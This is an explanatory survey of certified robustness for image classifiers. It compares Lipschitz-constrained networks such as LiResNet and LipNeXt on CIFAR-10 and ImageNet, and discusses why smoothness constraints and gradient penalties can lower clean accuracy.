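On ImageNet, LiResNet reached 45.6% clean accuracy and 35.0% certified accuracy at a perturbation budget of 36/255. These were the first deterministic certificates at that scale, and certifying all 50,000 validation images took less than a minute. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, had higher certified accuracy at the same budget. But its guarantees hold only with high probability, typically 99.9%, and each image needs about 100,000 extra passes through the network.

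### LipNeXt, with up to two billion parameters

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled the approach up by changing how orthogonal weights are trained. It updates the weights $W$ directly, without a separate matrix $\theta$. Each step turns the gradient into a small skew-symmetric matrix $A$ and replaces $W$ with $W\exp(A)$. Both $W$ and $\exp(A)$ are orthogonal, so the new weights are too.

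Since each update is small, a few terms of the exponential series are enough. If the 0.5 in the earlier example were 0.03, the first three terms would be wrong by about one part in ten million. These errors accumulate over thousands of updates, so the method computes a singular value decomposition once per pass through the data and resets all the singular values to 1.

LipNeXt also uses no convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with pixels wrapping around at the edges, preserves length only if its filter has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter just shifts the image. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, in four directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Removing the shifts lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 53.6%. The activation takes the absolute value of three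 quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. Ordinary attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, which rules out a standard transformer, otherwise the obvious design for a network this large.

The next table gives CIFAR-10 results from the same paper. The AOL network has nearly orthogonal layers, and BRONet (2025) has orthogonal layers built from reflections. Some networks were also trained on images from a generative model.

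| CIFAR-10 network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | No | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| LiResNet | 83 million | No | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
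| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

More data helped more than a new layer design. Training with generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy at a perturbation size of 36/255 by almost eight percentage points. With generated images, seven types of layer in networks of 59 to 83 million parameters all had certified accuracies between 76.4% and 78.3%. Increasing network size alone also has limited benefit on a small dataset. Without generated images, the larger LipNeXt had higher certified accuracy than the smaller one at 36/255 but lower accuracy at the two larger perturbation sizes.

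For ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for an L2 budget of 36/255 and a budget of 1, a common choice in work on randomized smoothing.

| ImageNet network | Generated images | Clean, trained for 36/255 | Certified, 36/255 | Clean, trained for 1 | Certified, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | No | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | No | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet | Yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
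| LipNeXt, 1 billion | No | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion | No | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At a budget of 1, LipNeXt clearly improves on LiResNet, with eight points more certified accuracy and more than twice the clean accuracy. At 36/255, the paper reports a three-point lead over prior work, but the BRONet trained on generated images trails LipNeXt by only half a point with 86 million parameters. LipNeXt used no generated images on ImageNet, so it might gain from them too.

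LipNeXt trains efficiently for its size. A pass through ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for the billion-parameter network on eight graphics cards, compared with 10.5 minutes for the much smaller BRONet. On a subset of 400 classes, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at a budget of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding more layers stopped helping at around 64.

### How far to trust a certificate, and what to compare it with

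The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, which computers don't use. Brau and colleagues report that other researchers formally verified a certifier, compared it with the reference code for GloRo, the training method behind LiResNet, and found flaws in that code that an attacker could exploit. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an L2 budget of 1.58, but attacks within that budget succeeded on more images than the code had left uncertified. The power method adds a subtler risk because it can underestimate a spectral norm, which makes the certified radius too large. LipNeXt avoids the power method but trains with 16-bit numbers that keep only two or three significant digits, so its guarantee depends on rounding errors throughout the computation.

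These certified accuracies are not directly comparable to AutoAttack scores in the L-infinity norm. Changing every value of an ImageNet picture by 4/255 moves it 43 times as far in L2 distance as the certified budget of 36/255 allows. But an L2 attacker with that budget may change a single value by 36 brightness steps, nine times the L-infinity limit. An L2 certificate of 36/255 covers every L-infinity attack only up to about 0.65/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.09/255 on ImageNet. LipNeXt's 41.2% is a guaranteed minimum accuracy under tiny L2 changes, while the gradient-penalized Swin-B's 51.56% under AutoAttack at 4/255 is its accuracy against a fixed set of attacks that make much larger L2 changes, so comparing the two doesn't show which network is more robust.

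## Why smoothness can reduce accuracy on clean images

Suppose two images of different classes are a distance $r$ apart. Let $f$ be the difference between the two classes' logits, and require $f$ to be at least $m$ at one image and at most $-m$ at the other. Then $f$ changes by at least $2m$ along the line between them, so somewhere on that line its slope is at least

$$\frac{2m}{r}.$$

In Huster and colleagues' measurements, 95% of CIFAR-10 images were at least 4.58 away from the nearest image of another class. Giving two images at that distance a margin of 2 each requires a slope of 0.87. A slope limit of 1 allows this, but a limit of 0.4 cuts the margins to 0.92.

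Accuracy falls because the loss is lower when margins are large, and a network with a limited slope can't give every image a large margin. Smaller margins alone don't change any labels, since $f$ can still be positive at one image and negative at the other. But minimizing the loss can mean misclassifying some images to give others larger margins. For example, suppose 90% of the training images sit at one point and belong to class A, and the other 10% sit at a distance of 1 and belong to class B. Let $f$ be the logit of B minus that of A. If its slope can't exceed 1, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when $f$ is −2.3 at the first point and −1.3 at the second, so the network labels everything A. The best solution labels both groups correctly only when the limit exceeds about 2.8.

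The same slope limit can therefore reduce clean accuracy on one dataset but not on another. Khan and colleagues applied one limit to three datasets and found that it raised clean accuracy by 0.12 points on MNIST, but lowered it by 2.66 points on CIFAR-10 and by 8.01 points on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

A gradient penalty applies only at the training images, so in principle a network could avoid the trade-off by being flat at both images and steep between them. Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017), in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models*, tested this on 100 noisy points from the curve $\sin(5x)$. Stronger penalties flattened the whole curve, even between the points. The network could represent a steplike curve, and learned one when they added a second copy of each point, 0.001 away and with the same value, but training on the original points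 alone did not produce one. A moderate penalty cut the squared error to a tenth of its unpenalized value, but the strongest penalty raised it to about 120 times that value. Image networks may behave somewhat differently, since the loss of the penalized Swin-B became steeper away from the images.

### How far apart the classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) asked in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* whether image classes are too close together for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. They measured the L-infinity distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class. The table gives the smallest distances they found. Restricted ImageNet contains only some of ImageNet's classes.

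| Dataset | From test to training images | Between training images | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

A classifier can protect two images of different classes only if they are more than twice the perturbation budget apart. All the distances in the table meet this condition once a handful of very noisy images and duplicates are removed from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet.

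Yang and colleagues then proved that separated classes allow a classifier that is perfectly accurate, robust and smooth. For two classes whose closest members are $2r$ apart, it is the sign of

$$f(x) = \frac{\operatorname{dist}(x, \text{class } -) - \operatorname{dist}(x, \text{class } +)}{2r}.$$

Neither distance can change faster than $x$ moves, so the slope of $f$ is at most $1/r$. At an image of the positive class, the second distance is zero and the first is at least $2r$, so $f$ is at least 1. In the two-point example, a margin of 1 and a separation of $2r$ require a slope of at least $1/r$, so no function with the same margins can be smoother. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods and is not inherent.

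The proof shows that such a classifier exists, but not that anyone can learn it. Computing $f$ requires the distance to every possible member of each class, including images nobody has collected. The separation is also a fairly weak property, since an L-infinity distance of 0.212 means only that two CIFAR-10 images differ by 54 brightness steps in at least one of their 3,072 values.

In one set of experiments, a gradient penalty lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.8% to 80.7% and left 21.3% accuracy under ten-step PGD at a budget of 0.031. Adversarial training gave 83.5% clean accuracy and 43.5% under the same attack. The two networks were almost equally steep around the test images, as estimated by searching for the largest change in the outputs within the budget. Since the penalized network was only half as robust, the penalty had probably reduced its margins along with its slope.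 Finlay and Oberman's stronger penalty had lowered clean accuracy by less than five points and given much more robustness, so a loss of 13 points is not typical of gradient penalties.

Part of the lost accuracy comes from poor generalization. The adversarially trained network classified 93% of its training images correctly under attack, but only 44% of the test images. On SVHN, adding dropout to TRADES raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the clean accuracy of adversarial training by only 1.7 points, did not improve its robustness, and left it almost nine points less accurate than ordinary training. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalize, and stresses the amount of training data.

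### What the loss rewards

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, argue that a Lipschitz limit doesn't restrict which labels a classifier can give. If a network has a Lipschitz constant of $L$, dividing its logits by $L$ lowers the constant to 1 without changing the labels or the distance to the decision boundary. They also prove that for practically any boundary between two classes, some function with a constant of 1 has that boundary. One such function is the distance to the boundary, counted as positive on one side and negative on the other. They trained a network with a constant of 1 to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels.

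These results are correct, but they don't show how large the margins are, and the network with random labels may have had tiny ones.

Béthune and colleagues multiply the logits by a temperature $\tau$ before computing the cross-entropy. An ordinary network can enlarge its logits during training, so $\tau$ hardly matters. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can't, and the usual setting of $\tau = 1$ then acts like the strict slope limit in the example with 90% and 10% of the images. They saw the same effect in a toy problem where each class had one large and one small cluster, and the network ignored the small clusters when $\tau$ was low. With a well-chosen $\tau$, a small convolutional network reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

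In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) trained 18-layer residual networks with different Lipschitz constants on CIFAR-10. They measured accuracy under AutoAttack at an L2 budget of 0.5 and certified accuracy at 36/255.

| Lipschitz constant | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.14% | 47.45% | 55.89% |
| 4 | 78.17% | 51.80% | 62.12% |
| 16 | 85.49% | 46.14% | 47.20% |
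| 32 | 86.73% | 41.93% | 30.83% |
| 128 | 88.55% | 32.76% | 0.77% |
| No limit | 92.95% | 0.28% | – |
| No limit, adversarial training | 86.99% | 61.88% | – |

Raising the constant from 1 to 4 improved all three measures, so the strictest limit brought no benefit. A lack of capacity can't explain the first network's worse results, because dividing the second network's logits by 4 gives a network with a constant of 1 and exactly the same labels and certified distances. Training at a constant of 1 failed to find such a network because the loss rewarded something else. The same reasoning applies up to a constant of 128, so the loss explains the whole range of clean accuracy, from 63% to 89%.

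The network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 was also severely underconfident, with an average confidence 23 percentage points below its accuracy. Chiron and colleagues explain that a low constant prevents the predicted probabilities from changing sharply between classes, even where the correct class changes sharply. *LipSSD* (2026) reports that the temperature controls the same trade-off in a network that locates objects in photographs.

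### A task where accuracy and robustness conflict

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a task that no classifier can solve both accurately and robustly. The label is +1 or −1, and one strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each of many weak features equals a small number $\eta$ times the label, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1.

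With $\eta = 0.03$, a single weak feature is hardly better than a guess. But the average of 10,000 weak features is 0.03 times the label, with noise of only 0.01, so its sign gives the right label about 99.9% of the time. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature against the label, which flips the sign of the average and makes the classifier wrong almost every time. The strong feature alone gives 95% accuracy on clean data and against any attack with a budget below 1.

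Tsipras and colleagues prove that with these numbers, a classifier with clean error $\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most $19\delta$. A classifier that is 99% accurate on clean data can therefore be at most 19% accurate under attack. More training data doesn't help, because the limit applies to every classifier.

A gradient penalty would push the network toward the strong feature. An L1 penalty is the same for all linear classifiers whose weights have absolute values that add up to 1. Among these, the classifier that uses the strong feature has a typical margin of 1, while the one that averages the weak features has a typical margin of 0.03. Under a strict limit on the slope, the strong feature gives a much lower loss, so the network uses it and loses almost five points of clean accuracy.

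The theorem assumes that the strong feature is sometimes wrong and that the budget is at least $2\eta$. Yang and colleagues reply that it doesn't apply to natural images, because Gaussian noise makes the theorem's two classes overlap, whereas image classes are separated by much more than the usual budgets. But their measurements could not have detected such overlap. In a sample of 50,000 examples from the task above, even the closest two examples with different labels would typically differ by more than 4 in some feature, about 70 times the attacker's budget. Random noise in thousands of features pushes any two examples far apart, so a large distance between collected images doesn't rule out the conflict.

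The conflict arises in natural images only if many weak features together predict the label better than the robust features do. Tsipras and colleagues found some evidence for this on MNIST, where an ordinary linear classifier gave weight even to pixels only weakly related to the label, while a robust one did not. They didn't show that this explains the lost accuracy on photographs.

### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

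Another argument concerns the size of the network. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider a model with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ examples with $d$ inputs each. The labels contain noise with variance $\sigma^2$. If the model's mean squared error on the training data is below $\sigma^2$ by an amount $\Delta$, then, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant is at least

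$$\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

A model can fit $n$ training images with about $n$ parameters, but it needs about $nd$ parameters to fit them with a Lipschitz constant that doesn't grow with the input dimension $d$.

The proof assumes isoperimetry, a property of Gaussian data and of points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. On such data, a function with a limited slope stays close to its average value almost everywhere. A given function with Lipschitz constant $L$ therefore fits $n$ random labels with probability at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ clearly different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$.

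The theorem also assumes that the parameters are of moderate size and that the function changes smoothly with them, which is reasonable for neural networks. Its assumptions of isoperimetry and label noise are more doubtful for natural images. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that without isoperimetry, about $n$ parameters may be enough for a smooth fit. Bubeck and Sellke suggest interpreting the noise as the difficult part of the task, such as the last few percent of error on MNIST. Their theorem is for squared error, but *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes an extension to common classification losses.

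Bubeck and Sellke also apply their theorem to ImageNet, in a discussion they call highly speculative. They guess that the images' effective dimension is a couple of orders of magnitude below the number of input values, and conclude that a good robust model needs 10 to 100 billion parameters. The largest LipNeXt has two billion. But their result depends almost entirely on the effective dimension, and one estimate they cite, about 40, would reduce the requirement to about 560 million parameters.

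Bubeck and Sellke's theorem applies only to models that fit the noise in their training labels, and they point out that stopping training when the error reaches the noise level avoids its conclusion. Failing to fit noise need not reduce accuracy on new images. A small, smooth network loses clean accuracy only if it also fails to fit unusual images with correct labels.

### Where a mild penalty helps

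Varga and colleagues found that gradient penalties improve accuracy most when training data are scarce. With 2,000 training images from CIFAR-10, a penalty on the gradient of a random mixture of the logits raised a residual network's accuracy from 55.6% to 59.2%, and double backpropagation raised it to 57.5%. With 2,000 images from MNIST, adding double backpropagation to dropout raised accuracy from 97.3% to 98.0%.

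On the full CIFAR-10 training set, with the usual random shifts and reflections, double backpropagation raised accuracy from 93.7% to at most 94.1%. The penalty on the logits did not clearly raise accuracy, and at higher strengths it lowered accuracy by about a percentage point. Each of these settings was trained only once, so the small differences may be due to chance. In another experiment, accuracy rose with the strength of double backpropagation up to a threshold and then collapsed.

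Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in adversarial training, which improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, but reduced it on full datasets. Chiron and colleagues developed a method that adjusts the Lipschitz constant during training until the network's confidence matches its accuracy. The resulting constant was 34.7 with 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and 5.2 with 1,000. A stricter limit is therefore appropriate when the data support fewer sharp distinctions.

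### Capacity, optimization and direction

A strong enough penalty can remove the network's ability to tell images apart. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues, 2026) examined networks whose Jacobian is zero at the training images. Near an image $x$, a ReLU network computes $Jx + b$, where $J$ is the Jacobian and $b$ is a constant offset. If $J$ is zero, the margin must come entirely from $b$, and weight decay limits how large $b$ can be.

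This argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because a network can still label images correctly when its margins are small. Walker and colleagues therefore trained a fully connected network on 1,000 MNIST images, using PGD, weight decay and a Jacobian penalty of varying strength. With weak penalties, the Jacobians grew during training. Only strong penalties drove them to zero, and the network's performance then deteriorated severely. Huster and colleagues' limit on ReLU networks is also a loss of capacity, but it results from the method used to bound the slope and appears even when the true slope is modest.

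Accuracy can also fall because the penalty makes training harder, even though the network could represent a better solution. With the same gradient penalty, replacing ReLU with GELU in Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' ResNet-50 raised clean accuracy from 17% to 60%, which is hard to explain by a difference in capacity. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the gradient-penalized CIFAR-10 network classified only 94.9% of its own training images correctly, while nearly all the other networks reached 99% or more. Either a lack of capacity or poor optimization could explain that shortfall. Béthune and colleagues acknowledge that training Lipschitz-constrained networks efficiently is still an open problem.

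The rest of the drop in accuracy arises because a Frobenius penalty penalizes slope equally in every direction, whether or not that slope helps classification. Suppose the gap between two logits is $3x_1 + 4x_2$ and the image is $(1, 0)$. The gap is 3 and the boundary is 3/5 = 0.6 away. The slope along $x_2$ contributes nothing to the gap at this image, but an attacker can exploit it. Removing it moves the boundary to a distance of 1 and leaves the gap at 3, so the loss on this image doesn't increase. A mild penalty can therefore remove this slope without reducing the gap. After that, only the slope along $x_1$ is left, and reducing it also reduces the gap.

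*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) studies residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 and distinguishes changes that turn an image into another realistic image from changes that lead away from realistic images. As regularization increased, the networks first became less sensitive to the unrealistic changes. Under stronger regularization, they also became less sensitive to the realistic ones, and accuracy fell steeply. This happened with every type of regularization tested.

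A limit on the weights is even less selective, because it applies at every possible input and in every direction. In Chiron and colleagues' table, the network with a Lipschitz constant of 32 has almost the same clean accuracy as the adversarially trained one, but is 20 points less accurate under AutoAttack.
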